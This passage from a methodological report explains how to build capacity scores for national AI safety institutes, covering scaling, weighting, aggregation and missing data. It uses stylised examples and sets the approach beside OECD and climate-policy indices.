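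Much British work is private for such reasons. The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its red team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then passed the findings to the company so that it could fix the flaws. The institute's July 2026 study of open models also cited internal tests from 2025, a year in which only one British evaluation counts under the rules.

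Governments can also keep the rules for testing secret. In November 2026 the White House refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't estimate how many private tests the center is supposed to carry out.

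### Adjusting for depth

A simple count gives the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 the same weight as a study of three models on 19 benchmarks. If governments or funders began to use the count, institutes would have a reason to publish many small reports. AISI could have published its capture-the-flag results and its network simulations for Mythos Preview in separate posts. The rule on repeat tests would merge those two, but it wouldn't stop an institute from running cheap public benchmarks on a dozen minor models.

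One remedy is to give a report 1 point if it covers a single area, 2 points if it covers several, and half a point if the institute itself calls the results preliminary. The table applies this illustrative scale to the eleven reports and splits the points for joint work equally among the institutes involved.

| Measure, 2024 to 2026 | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, full credit for joint work | 8 | 6 |
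| Reports, joint work split | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Depth points, all areas | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Depth points, risk areas only | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Britain leads in both simple counts, but the United States moves ahead when the count gives points for breadth. The last row removes the advantage the United States gains from testing subjects such as mathematics and abstract reasoning, which are not risks in themselves. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro then gets 1 point instead of 2, because cyberattacks are the only risk it tests directly. If censorship does not count as a risk either, the American total falls to 6.25.

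The adjustment also makes the American decline easier to see. With credit for joint work split, the center's output fell from 2 reports in 2025 to 1.5 in 2026, a 25 percent drop. Its depth points fell from 4 to 2.25 (44 percent), and its depth points in risk areas alone fell from 4 to 1.25 (69 percent).

But breadth is only part of an evaluation's depth. The Kimi K2 Thinking report earned 2 points mainly for its eight benchmarks, several of them sets of exam-style questions. The Mythos Preview report earned 1 point, although one of its tasks would take an expert 20 hours and the institute had to build the network for it. A scale that rewarded long or specially built tasks would favour Britain. Until coders agree on such a scale, the simple count with joint work split is the easiest to reproduce, and the depth points can show whether a ranking depends on using that count, as the ranking of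 Britain and the United States does.

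## Scaling, weighting and combining the indicators

The British institute has published more evaluations than the American center, and the EU AI Office has legal powers that neither has. To turn such facts into one capacity score, a researcher has to put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much each counts, and choose a formula to combine them.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten steps for building an index. The first is to define what the index should measure. For capacity, this means choosing between the ability to test models and the ability to reduce risk. The handbook's running example applies the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling, to 23 countries.

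### Putting the indicators on one scale

Budgets are in dollars, staff in people and legal powers in points, so adding them up directly would make no sense. The most common remedy is min-max scaling:

score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the institute's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values in the data. The weakest institute gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

Suppose three institutes have yearly budgets of $80 million, $10 million and $1 million. The first is roughly the planned British budget for 2026/27, the second is the American center's regular funding, and the third is an invented figure for a small office. If the scale's minimum is $1 million, the small office scores 0, the same as a country with no institute. A minimum of zero dollars is better, and gives scores of 1, 0.125 and 0.0125.

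Dividing by the largest budget makes each institute's score depend on that budget as well as its own. If the British budget rose to $120 million, the American score would fall from 0.125 to 0.083, even though the American center's budget had not changed. The OECD describes two ways to handle this. A researcher can use the maximum from the whole period, but then has to recalculate all the old scores whenever a budget exceeds it. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the first year's maximum and accept that later scores may exceed 1. For a series that starts with very small institutes, dividing by a fixed round figure such as $100 million is easier to explain than either method.

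Some indices also trim extreme values. The Environmental Sustainability Index, for example, moves values outside the middle 95 percent to the nearest end of that range. With thirteen institutes, trimming would mostly change the British figure, which reflects a real difference that a capacity score should show.

Logarithmic scaling reduces the gap between large and small institutes. The argument for it is that the first ten researchers add more to what an institute can do than a rise from 100 to 110. The Technology Achievement Index treats telephones and electricity this way because they matter most at early stages of development. One version of the formula is:

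score = ln(x / f) / ln(max / f)

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher has to choose a floor, f. An institute at or below the floor scores 0. The table shows the same three budgets under different floors.

| Scaling | $80 million | $10 million | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, starting from zero | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $5 million | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $1 million | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
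| Logarithmic, floor of $100,000 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Logarithmic, floor of $10,000 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The $10 million budget scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.77, depending on the floor. As the floor approaches zero, the score of every institute with any money approaches 1. A very low floor would therefore make the index close to the adoption count it was meant to replace.

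Researchers often avoid the problem of zeros by taking the logarithm of 1 + x, but this still imposes a floor, which depends on the unit of measurement. The $10 million institute scores 0.55 when budgets are measured in millions of dollars and 0.89 when they are measured in dollars.

The floor should correspond to something real, such as the cost of the smallest team that could test a model. If that team has five technical people, and each costs $640,000 to $800,000 a year, as the British and American figures suggest, the floor is between $3.2 million and $4 million. The $10 million institute then scores between 0.31 and 0.35. The team size of five is a guess, but stating it lets readers dispute it.

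Rank scaling ignores the size of the gaps:

score = (n − r) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of institutes and r is the institute's position from the top. Extreme values have no special effect on ranks, but a step from $10 million to $80 million counts the same as one from $1 million to $10 million.

Adding up ranks can also change the order of some institutes when others are added to or removed from the list. In one of the OECD's examples, seven indicators rank four countries, and points for rank give totals of 13 for country a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. If we remove d, which came last, the totals become 6 for a, 7 for b and 8 for c, so the order of the other three reverses. This is a serious drawback for an index of AI safety institutes, because researchers disagree about which bodies belong on the list, and dropping China's association, for example, could change the order of the other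 institutes.

### Choosing the weights

Most indices use equal weights, according to the OECD. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they are still a judgement about what each indicator is worth. Suppose that annual budgets run from 0 to $80 million, legal powers run from 0 to 5 points, and the index is a simple average of the scaled indicators. One point for legal powers then adds as much to the index as $16 million in annual budget. If the highest budget rises to $120 million and the researcher rescales, one point adds as much as $24 million, although the weights are the same. A researcher who cannot defend these exchange rates should change either the scale or the weights.

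Equal weighting also double-counts overlapping indicators, such as budget and staff. Some researchers therefore give less weight to strongly correlated indicators, but the OECD advises also considering what the indicators mean. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but could still measure different aspects of technology adoption.

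The simplest way to set **expert weights** is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the indicators, then average the answers. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators. The OECD recommends experts on the whole subject over specialists in one indicator, and warns that experts may give more points to what they think needs urgent attention than to what is important. Many of the people who know AI safety institutes well also work for one, or used to, and somebody from the EU AI Office may see legal powers differently from somebody who tests models in London. A panel should therefore publish the range of its answers along with the average.

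Experts can also compare the indicators two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Five indicators require ten comparisons. The answers partly overlap, so the researcher can check whether an expert has been consistent.

**Principal component analysis** derives weights from the data. In the simplest version, the researcher uses the weights that make the weighted sum of the indicators vary most between institutes. Indicators that rise and fall together get large weights, so budget, staff and computing power would probably get most of the weight. Legal powers might get almost none, or even a negative weight, because few institutes have them, however important those powers are.

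The OECD uses a more elaborate version that first sorts the indicators into correlated groups, but the results still depend on technical choices. Using a different statistical method to find the groups reduced the weight of university enrolment in the Technology Achievement Index from 0.16 to 0.02. The handbook also advises against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, as it is with thirteen institutes and many missing figures.

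**Benefit-of-the-doubt weights** are different for each institute. A computer finds the weights that give an institute its best possible score:

score of institute c = the maximum of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the institute's scaled indicators. No weight may be negative, and no institute may score more than 1 with the chosen weights. Governments like this method because none of them can complain that the weights are unfair. But any institute that leads on a single indicator can score 1. Britain could do so by putting all its weight on staff, and the EU AI Office by putting all its weight on powers. The American center would get 0.69 by putting all its weight on published evaluations, where it has 4.5 reports to Britain's 6.5 after splitting joint work, and its small budget would not affect the score. An institute with a score of 1 also cannot improve, so this method cannot show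 growth over time.

The choice of weighting method can change rankings considerably. In the OECD's comparison of five methods, Norway ranked 5th of 23 countries with benefit-of-the-doubt weights, 12th with equal weights and 16th with paired comparisons. Finland ranked first, or tied for first, with all five. Weights usually matter more for an institute or country with mixed results across the indicators, such as the EU AI Office, than for one that does well on most of them.

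Kovacic writes in *Step 5*, a set of JRC training slides, that there is no "one-size-fits-all" way to set weights. For AI safety institutes, the most practical choice is to give equal weights to a few indicators that overlap little, then show how the results change with weights from experts.

### Why a weight differs from an indicator's influence

An indicator's influence depends on its weight, how much its values vary and how strongly they correlate with the other indicators. An indicator with a quarter of the weight therefore does not necessarily explain a quarter of the differences between institutes. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examines this common misunderstanding.

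When two indicators have equal weights, the one whose scores vary more has more influence on the index. For example, if staff and publication scores are weighted equally and uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, staff accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the index (0.09 out of 0.10). The publication scores are too similar to affect the ranking much.

To measure influence, Becker and colleagues use the correlation ratio:

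Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the index and xᵢ is one indicator. E[y | xᵢ] is the average index score among institutes with a given value of that indicator. Sᵢ is the share of the variance in the index predictable from that indicator alone. If the relationship is a straight line, Sᵢ equals the square of the ordinary correlation between xᵢ and y.

A hypothetical index shows the effect of overlap between indicators. It gives budget, staff, computing power and legal powers a weight of 25 percent each, and all four have the same variance. The three resource indicators (budget, staff and computing power) have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and none with legal powers. Each resource indicator then has a correlation ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.11 for legal powers. (The ratios add up to more than 1 because the resource indicators share much of their information.) The index therefore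 mostly measures resources, although a reader would expect from the equal weights that legal powers matter as much as budget.

Becker and colleagues also provide a way to calculate the weights that would give each indicator a chosen degree of influence. In the invented example, all four indicators would have equal influence if powers had a weight of 46 percent and each resource indicator had 18 percent. A researcher would have to accept these weights to claim that all four indicators matter equally, but the calculation doesn't show that the weights are right. With only thirteen institutes, the correlations would be uncertain, so the method is better for finding a dominant indicator than for setting exact weights. A quick check is to leave out one indicator at a time and see which omission changes the ranking most.

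### Arithmetic and geometric means

An arithmetic mean adds the weighted scores, and a geometric mean multiplies them:

arithmetic score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric score = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

The weights add up to 1 in both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. The two differ mainly in compensation, which is how much a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. The OECD compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 to a country with 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, because multiplication reduces the effect of one very high value.

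The two formulas also differ in how much an improvement raises the score. The first country's geometric mean increases by 19 percent if it raises one of its low values from 1 to 2, while the second's increases by only 4 percent if it raises one value from 6 to 7. A government that wanted to raise its geometric mean would therefore work on its weakest indicator.

Whether a high score on one indicator should compensate for a low score on another depends on how the indicators work together. An institute with a hundred researchers and no access to any model cannot test anything, and neither can one with full access and no researchers. An arithmetic mean of staff and access would give both institutes half the maximum score, while a geometric mean would correctly give them zero. But an institute can test models without legal powers, as the British one does by agreement. A geometric mean that included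 powers would give the British institute zero, although it has the best record of published tests. Multiplying indicators is therefore suitable only when each one is indispensable.

### How the choices decide between Britain and the EU

Stylised scores for Britain and the EU show how much depends on these decisions.

| | Budget | Staff | Powers | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
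| EU | b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The EU's budget score is an unknown b between 0 and 1, because the only published sum for the AI Office is for setting it up. Giving both bodies the maximum staff score is generous to the EU, since the Office's total includes many people who probably don't test models. The zero for publications is assumed for the example and doesn't mean the Office has evaluated nothing.

With an arithmetic mean, the two scores are:

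Britain = w(budget) + w(staff) + w(publications)

EU = b × w(budget) + w(staff) + w(powers)

The staff terms are the same and cancel out. The EU therefore ranks higher only if:

w(powers) > w(publications) + (1 − b) × w(budget)

For the EU to outscore Britain, the weight on powers has to more than make up for the EU's missing publications and smaller budget. With equal weights, the EU can at most tie with Britain, and only when b is 1. If b is 0.5, Britain scores 0.75 and the EU 0.625.

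Suppose a researcher raises the weight on powers and divides the rest equally among the other three indicators. With b at 0.5, the EU takes the lead once powers have more than a third of the total weight. If the EU's staff score were also 0.5, that threshold would rise to 40 percent.

A geometric mean gives both bodies zero, because each has a zero on one indicator, so they score the same as an office with no money, staff, powers or publications. A common fix is to replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result much as the floor of a logarithmic scale does. If it is 0.01 and powers have 30 percent of the weight, the EU leads Britain by 0.29 to 0.25. With the same weights, Britain leads on the arithmetic mean by 0.70 to 0.65.

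Another method, which allows no compensation, compares two institutes indicator by indicator and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each is ahead. Britain leads on budget and publications, the EU leads on powers, and they tie on staff. The EU wins only if powers have more weight than budget and publications combined. The size of a lead does not matter, so a budget advantage of 1 percent counts as much as one of 50 percent.

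The table shows how much weight the powers indicator must have for the EU to lead under each method, with b set to 0.5 and the other three indicators weighted equally.

| Method | Weight on powers above which the EU leads |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by 0.01 | 28 percent |
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by 0.1 | 30 percent |
| Arithmetic mean | 33 percent |
| Indicator-by-indicator comparison | 40 percent |

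Comparing institutes in pairs can also fail to produce a ranking when there are more than two. The OECD illustrates this with an example from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, which compares three options on 60 indicators. Option a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25, so none of them comes first.

Better data could narrow down b, but it can't determine how much legal power a published evaluation is worth. The ranking of Britain and the EU therefore depends partly on the researcher's priorities, and anyone who publishes it should give the weight at which it reverses.

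### Two ways of measuring climate policy

Researchers on climate policy have had to solve a similar problem, because counting policies gives a weak subsidy and a strict emissions limit the same value. In 2015 Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert proposed an alternative, the Index of Climate Policy Activity, in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*. They applied it to energy policies in Austria, Germany and Britain.† (Daggers again mark details that still need checking, here against the original article.)

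The index gives each policy an intensity between 0 and 1, based on six measures:†

- **Objectives:** how ambitious the policy's target is.
- **Scope:** how many of the relevant activities or groups it covers.
- **Integration:** whether it belongs to a wider package of policies.
- **Budget:** how much money the government has set aside for it.
- **Implementation:** whether the rules say who must carry it out and what happens if they don't.
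- **Monitoring:** whether somebody checks the results.

A country's score for the year is the sum of the intensities of all its policies in force, whereas a simple count adds 1 for each policy. Suppose one country has ten policies with an intensity of 0.2 each and another has four with an intensity of 0.6 each. The first leads by ten to four in a count, but the second leads by 2.4 to 2 in the index. The index can also rise when a government strengthens an existing policy, while a count would stay the same. A capacity score changes the adoption count in the same way, with institutes in place of policies.

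The sum still mixes the number of policies with their strength. A score of 2.4 could come from four fairly strong policies or twelve very weak ones, so it is useful to publish the count and the average intensity as well.

Different kinds of policy are also difficult to compare by intensity. Schulze and Schoenefeld (2023) point out in *Measuring climate change adaptation policy output* that a policy's strictness depends heavily on its context. Their index, which measures how towns prepare for heat, floods and drought, has two dimensions and leaves out intensity.

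The first dimension covers institutions, with equal weights for a town's adaptation plans, new staff posts and cross-department working groups. The second covers practical measures, such as planting drought-tolerant trees or creating areas to hold floodwater. Schulze and Schoenefeld listed 39 measures in seven areas and calculated the share of measures in each area that each town had adopted. They weighted the areas equally because they had no prior reason to do otherwise.

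A survey of all 422 municipalities in the German state of Hessen in 2020 and 2021 got usable answers from half of them, 211. Scores for institutions and measures had a correlation of only 0.4. On institutions, 111 towns scored zero, but only 6 scored zero on measures. Many towns were therefore doing some practical work without a plan or dedicated staff, while those with strong institutions usually had measures too. This pattern is the opposite of symbolic adoption. However, the towns reported on themselves, and some may have exaggerated.

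Schulze and Schoenefeld also averaged the two dimensions into one score, which can hide differences between towns. One group of 65 towns averaged 0.29 out of 10 on institutions and 3.95 on measures, for a combined score of 2.12. A town that scored about 2 on both would get nearly the same combined score, even though it would have a different problem to solve.

The average can also hide causes that affect only one component. Schulze and Schoenefeld found that towns with growing populations tended to have stronger institutions but not more measures. They found no clear link between population growth and the combined score. The link with institutions depended heavily on the larger cities, so it may not hold in small towns.

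For AI safety institutes, one dimension could be resources and the other published work. This would distinguish a well-staffed institute that publishes nothing from a small one that publishes a lot, whereas an average might give both the same score.

### Publishing a profile instead of a single score

Some researchers think the work should stop once the indicators are ready. The OECD cites Sharpe's distinction between "aggregators", who combine indicators into a bottom line, and "non-aggregators", who object that the weights are arbitrary. Non-aggregators would publish a profile listing each institute's indicators side by side.

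The comparison of Britain and the EU supports the case against combining the indicators into a single score. From the four stylised scores, a reader can see that Britain publishes tests and the EU can compel companies. The combined scores of 0.75 and 0.625 show only that Britain is ahead, and that ranking no longer holds if powers get enough weight. A single score can also mislead people who don't see how it was calculated. The OECD, which publishes such indices itself, acknowledges that users "easily and often" misinterpret them when the method is not transparent.

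A profile can still support some rankings. If one institute is at least as good as another on every indicator and better on at least one, it scores higher on an arithmetic mean with any positive weights. Britain's institute leads the American center on budget, staff and number of reports, and ties with it on powers, so it ranks higher. But if the researcher measures publications by depth points across all areas, the American center leads on that indicator, and the ranking again depends on the weights.

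Aggregators reply that people need a summary. Many readers faced with five columns of figures for thirteen institutes will form an overall impression anyway, using weights that nobody can check, whereas published weights are at least open to criticism. A single figure also attracts attention from journalists and politicians, which may put pressure on governments to fund their institutes properly. The United Nations defended its Human Development Index by saying that poor data are "an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index". That defence addresses missing budget data, but not the objection that the weights are arbitrary.

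In the study of diffusion, the strongest reply to objections to a single score is that the adoption count already is one. It gives full weight to every body on the list and none to anything else, and few people would defend those weights. A researcher who wants to replace the count with a curve needs one number for each institute at each date.

That number can come from a single indicator. Technical staff can be added up across institutes without weights, and the total is the number of people available to test models. It ignores differences in skill, access and legal powers, so the profile should appear beside it. A second curve can show published evaluations. Researchers who also want a combined score can present it as one possible summary, along with its weights and the points at which the ranking changes.

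## Missing figures and the uncertainty of the scores

A capacity score needs a value for each of its five indicators, but no AI safety institute has publicly available figures for all of them. The researcher must decide how to handle the gaps, and this decision can change a ranking more than the choice of weights does.

### What the public data cover

The grid shows where the figures for each jurisdiction come from, as of November 2026. "Official" means the figure comes from the institute, its government or a law. "Reported" means it comes from a journalist, researcher or website, and "estimated" means somebody has to calculate it from other figures. "Absent" means no usable figure has turned up, although budget documents in Japanese, Korean or French might contain some.

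| Jurisdiction | Budget | Staff | Computing | Powers | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Official | Official | Absent | Reported | Official |
| United States | Official | Estimated | Absent | Reported | Official |
| Japan | Absent | Reported | Absent | Reported | Absent |
| European Union | Absent | Reported | Absent | Official | Absent |
| Canada | Estimated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
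| Singapore | Reported | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| South Korea | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reported | Absent |
| France | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| India | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reported |
| Australia | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Germany | Absent | Absent | Absent | Reported | Absent |
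| Malaysia | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Only 17 of the 65 cells (26 percent) have a figure, and 6 (9 percent) have an official one. The computing column is empty, and without it the share of cells with a figure rises to about a third. Britain and the United States account for 8 of the 17 figures.

Some of the filled cells are weak. The European and Japanese staff figures include people who don't test models, and China's zero for evaluations dates from June 2025. Singapore's budget figure of S$10 million a year comes from veda.ng, which relies on unofficial write-ups.

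The gaps also last a long time. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed the funding of the Japanese and French institutes as "unclear", and both figures are still missing. Japan has since said it will double its institute's staff and budget, but veda.ng found no audited figure for the resulting staff or budget.

### Why the gaps are not random

The OECD handbook distinguishes three patterns of missing data. In the first, gaps have nothing to do with any of the data, as when a clerk loses a page. In the second, they depend on something the researcher can observe. New institutes may publish less than old ones, for example, but among institutes of the same age the gaps are random. In the third, they depend on the missing value itself, as when rich households are less likely to report their income.

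Whether an AI safety institute publishes its figures probably depends on the figures themselves, for two opposite reasons. An institute with three employees has little to report and may prefer not to advertise its size. A security body may have plenty of staff and computers but keep the numbers from rivals and from the companies it tests. An empty cell could therefore mean a very low value or a high one.

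Other gaps have more ordinary causes. An institute built from existing organisations, like the French one, may have no budget line of its own. Reading the relevant laws could probably fill most of the seven empty cells for legal powers.

The OECD warns that no statistical test can show that gaps in the data depend on the missing values, and most methods for filling the gaps assume that they don't. A researcher who suspects such a dependence has to build it into the analysis, using assumptions that may influence the result.

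### Four treatments of a missing value

The staff column shows how different ways of handling missing figures change the total. Suppose Britain has 100 staff, the EU 125, the United States 25 and Japan 23, and nine institutes have no figure. The American figure is near the middle of the estimates, and the range in the last row is a guess.

| Treatment of the nine gaps | Total staff | Average per institute |
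|---|---|---|
| Drop the nine institutes | 273 | 68 |
| Enter zero | 273 | 21 |
| Enter 23 for each, as in Japan | 480 | 37 |
| Enter the average of the four known figures | 887 | 68 |
| Give a range of 3 to 50 for each | 300 to 723 | 23 to 56 |

A researcher who adds up staff and leaves out the nine institutes with no staff figure gets the same total as if those institutes employed nobody. The OECD cites a rule of thumb against deleting cases when more than 5 percent of an indicator's values are missing, and 69 percent of the staff figures are missing. Keeping only the institutes with a figure for every indicator except computing power would leave just those of Britain and the United States.

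Entering zero for a missing figure is right only when there is evidence that the true figure is zero. Otherwise it gives secretive institutes low scores, as if they were small. It can also create false growth, because an institute that publishes its staff count for the first time will appear to have hired everyone that year.

**Imputing** a missing figure means filling the gap with an estimate, often the value of a similar body or an average. Both methods can be very inaccurate with so few institutes. According to veda.ng, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put most institutes' annual budgets at around $10 million in 2024. The closest published figure for India is a ceiling of 204.6 million rupees (less than $3 million) for the part of the national AI programme that covers safety. Entering $10 million for India would be more than three times even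 that ceiling.

One way to check an imputation method is to hide a known value and see how well the method recovers it. If we hide Japan's staff count of 23 and estimate it as the average of the other three institutes' counts, we get 83.

A single imputed value also looks as certain as a real one. To avoid this, multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with different plausible values and combines the results, using a formula in the OECD handbook:

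total variance = W + (1 + 1/N) × B

N is the number of completed datasets, W is the average variance within them, and B is the variance between their results. Suppose five datasets give average staff numbers of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, each with a standard error of 10. W is then 100 and B is 62.5, so the total variance, W + (1 + 1/N)B, is 175 and the standard error is 13.2. A researcher who had imputed only once would have reported a standard error of 10. But the usual forms of multiple imputation assume that whether a figure is missing doesn't depend on its value.

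**Giving a range** requires fewer assumptions and is the best default for institutes. Its main disadvantage is that the range can be too wide to rank them.

### How far one missing number can move a score

Suppose an institute has a yearly budget of $8 million and an unknown number of technical staff. Its score is the average of a budget indicator and a staff indicator, each scaled so that the maximum, the British figures of $80 million and 100 staff, equals 1. The budget indicator is therefore 0.1.

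| Staff figure entered | Reason | Arithmetic score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missing value treated as zero | 0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | $800,000 per employee, as in Britain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | Entire budget spent on staff at $200,000 each | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 68 | Average of the four known institutes | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 100 | Top of the scale | 0.55 | 0.32 |

With no other information, the arithmetic score could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. The budget narrows the range, because $8 million pays for at most 40 people at $200,000 each, so the highest possible score falls to 0.25. Staff on loan from other employers could raise it. The average of 68 staff is impossible under the same assumption, so imputed values need checking against the rest of the data.

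With a budget of $10 million and between 18 and 33 staff, the American center scores 0.15 to 0.23, so the invented institute could still rank above or below it.

### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model treats capacity as a hidden trait that affects several imperfect indicators. It works much like the statistical model of agencies' legal independence, but it can also use continuous measures such as tax revenue. The best-known applications cover whole states. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, estimate the capacity of states to defend themselves, keep order, provide basic administration and raise taxes. For each indicator, their main model has the form:

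x = c + λy + ε

Here x is a country's value on the indicator in a given year, and y is the country's hidden capacity. The indicator has its own starting level, c, and λ measures how strongly the indicator rises with capacity. The last term, ε, is error. An indicator with a lot of error has little influence on the estimate of y.

A computer draws many sets of values for the unknowns, favouring those that fit the data and the researchers' starting assumptions. The average of the draws for y is the country's score, and their spread gives an error band. If a country lacks one indicator, the model estimates the score from the others instead of counting the missing one as zero, and the band usually becomes wider.

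Hanson and Sigman used 94,135 data points, drawn from 21 indicators and covering up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. Half of the yearly country records had at least 12 of the 21 indicators. To check the scores, they used an experiment by other researchers, who had posted letters to invalid addresses around the world. Among countries of similar wealth, those with a capacity score one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more letters.

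Hanson and Sigman found almost no correlation between state capacity and the number of police officers per person (0.03), and only a weak one between state capacity and the number of military personnel (0.26). They suggest that weak states may enlarge their forces because they are weak, or that skill matters more than numbers. A count of technical staff is a more direct measure of an institute's ability to run tests than a count of police officers is of state capacity, but it could mislead in the same way.

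They also tried models with two or three hidden traits, but only the single-trait model gave consistent results. They take this as a sign that taxation, force and administration support one another in practice. A single trait may not fit AI safety institutes so well, since the EU AI Office has strong legal powers, while the British institute has none but publishes the most evaluations.

The larger obstacle is the small number of institutes. Hanson and Sigman don't give a minimum sample, but we can compare the number of unknowns with the amount of data. If we leave out computing power, we have to estimate a c, a λ and an error size for each of four indicators, and a y for each of 13 institutes. That makes 25 unknowns, or 23 after fixing two of them to set the scale, but the grid has only 17 values. The study of states has about 11 data points for every unknown.

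A model of the institutes would still produce scores, but the starting assumptions would make up for the missing data, so the scores and error bands would mostly reflect those assumptions. Adding earlier years would help only a little, since an institute's staff usually changes little from one year to the next. A better option might be to estimate c and λ from a larger group of technical agencies, such as cybersecurity centres and standards bodies, and apply them to the institutes. The researcher would have to assume that budgets and staff indicate capacity equally well in both groups.

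### Simulating the ranks

Researchers can instead calculate the index many times under different assumptions and see which ranks hold. The OECD describes this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, in three steps:

1. Give each uncertain input a set of possible values and a probability for each. The inputs include missing figures, weights and scaling rules.
2. Draw one value at random for each input, calculate all the scores and rank them.
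3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range of ranks for each institute.

The handbook's design for its technology index uses random draws to set how the scores are calculated. One draw determines whether to impute a missing value or enter zero. Others select one of three scaling rules, one of three weighting methods and one of three ways of combining the indicators. Another determines whether to leave out an indicator, and the last selects which of 20 experts' weights to use.

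A small example with four institutes has few enough combinations to calculate them all. It uses budget and staff only, and each of the five uncertain inputs has two equally likely values:

- **American staff:** 18 or 33, with a budget of $10 million.
- **Japanese budget:** $5 million or $15 million, with 23 staff.
- **The invented institute's staff:** 0 or 40, with a budget of $8 million.
- **Weights:** equal, or 25 percent for budget and 75 percent for staff.
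- **Scaling:** from zero to the British figures, or logarithmic with floors of $4 million and 5 staff.

The table shows how often each institute takes each rank in the 32 combinations.

| Institute | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Japan | 0 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Invented institute | 0 | 13 | 2 | 17 |

Britain ranks first in all 32 combinations, so a researcher could safely publish that result. The other three can each rank anywhere from second to fourth, so giving them a fixed order would be misleading. The invented institute's average rank of 3.1 is also a poor summary, because it ranks third in only 2 of the 32 combinations.

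The same calculations show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a rank. The OECD recommends measuring this as the share of the rank's variance that each input explains on its own, using the same formula as the correlation ratio for an indicator's influence. The invented institute's staff figure explains 83 percent of the variance in its rank, while the weights and the scaling rule explain about 2 percent each. Finding out how many people work there would therefore reduce the uncertainty in its rank far more than further debate about weights.

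These percentages depend on the chosen values. A narrower range for the staff figure would reduce its influence, and adding legal powers to the index would make the weights matter more. The counts are probabilities only if the researcher has good reason to consider the input values equally likely.

### A minimum disclosure form

The institutes could fill most of the gaps by answering the same few questions each year. veda.ng suggests asking governments for the number of technical staff on the payroll, the money released this fiscal year, and whether the law lets the institute restrict a model.

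Experience with public registers of governments' own AI systems suggests keeping the form short. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The American inventory had fields for 21 of the 23 types of information they looked for, but on average each field was filled in for only 55 percent of its records. Argentina's had five and Singapore's had eight, and both were complete. However, short registers can leave out the most important information, and only two of the registers had a field for external evaluation.

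Das and Guha recommend using a common core of questions with optional modules, and clearly distinguishing questions that weren't asked from those left blank. The core for institutes could have six items.

| Item | Answer | Likely cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandate, parent body and date of last update | None |
| Money spent | Total for the last financial year, with its dates | Low |
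| Technical staff | Full-time equivalents on 31 December, and who pays them | Low for a total, higher by speciality |
| Computing power | Accelerator-hours used, within broad bands | Moderate |
| Legal powers | The law and article for each power | None |
| Model tests | Number published and number kept private | Moderate to high |

Each answer would also need a code showing whether it is a figure, a true zero, not recorded, or withheld for security. A researcher could then tell an institute that has no computers from one that will not discuss them.

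The risks of disclosure listed in the table are judgements. Britain already publishes its institute's planned budget and a minimum number of technical staff, so publishing yearly totals would probably reveal little more. Breaking down staff by speciality is riskier, because it could show a hostile state that only two people work on biological weapons risks. Exact computing figures might help a developer guess how thoroughly an institute can test its model.

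The number of private tests is the most sensitive item. If an institute ran one private test in a year when only one company released a major model, outsiders could identify the company from the total. Publishing the number a year late and as a range, such as "1 to 5", would reduce this risk, but outsiders would then have less recent information.

A very small institute would mainly risk embarrassment by publishing its staff count, and it might claim a security reason to avoid admitting that it has two employees. A parliamentary committee or national auditor could check the real figure in private and confirm only that the reason is genuine. Researchers could then exclude zero from the institute's range.

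## Turning scores into a weighted curve of spread

The adoption count gives one number for each date. To set a measure of capacity beside it, a researcher has to combine the scores of the separate institutes into one number for each date too. Four quantities are useful here:

N(t) = number of jurisdictions with an institute at date t

C(t) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

average intensity = C(t) / N(t)

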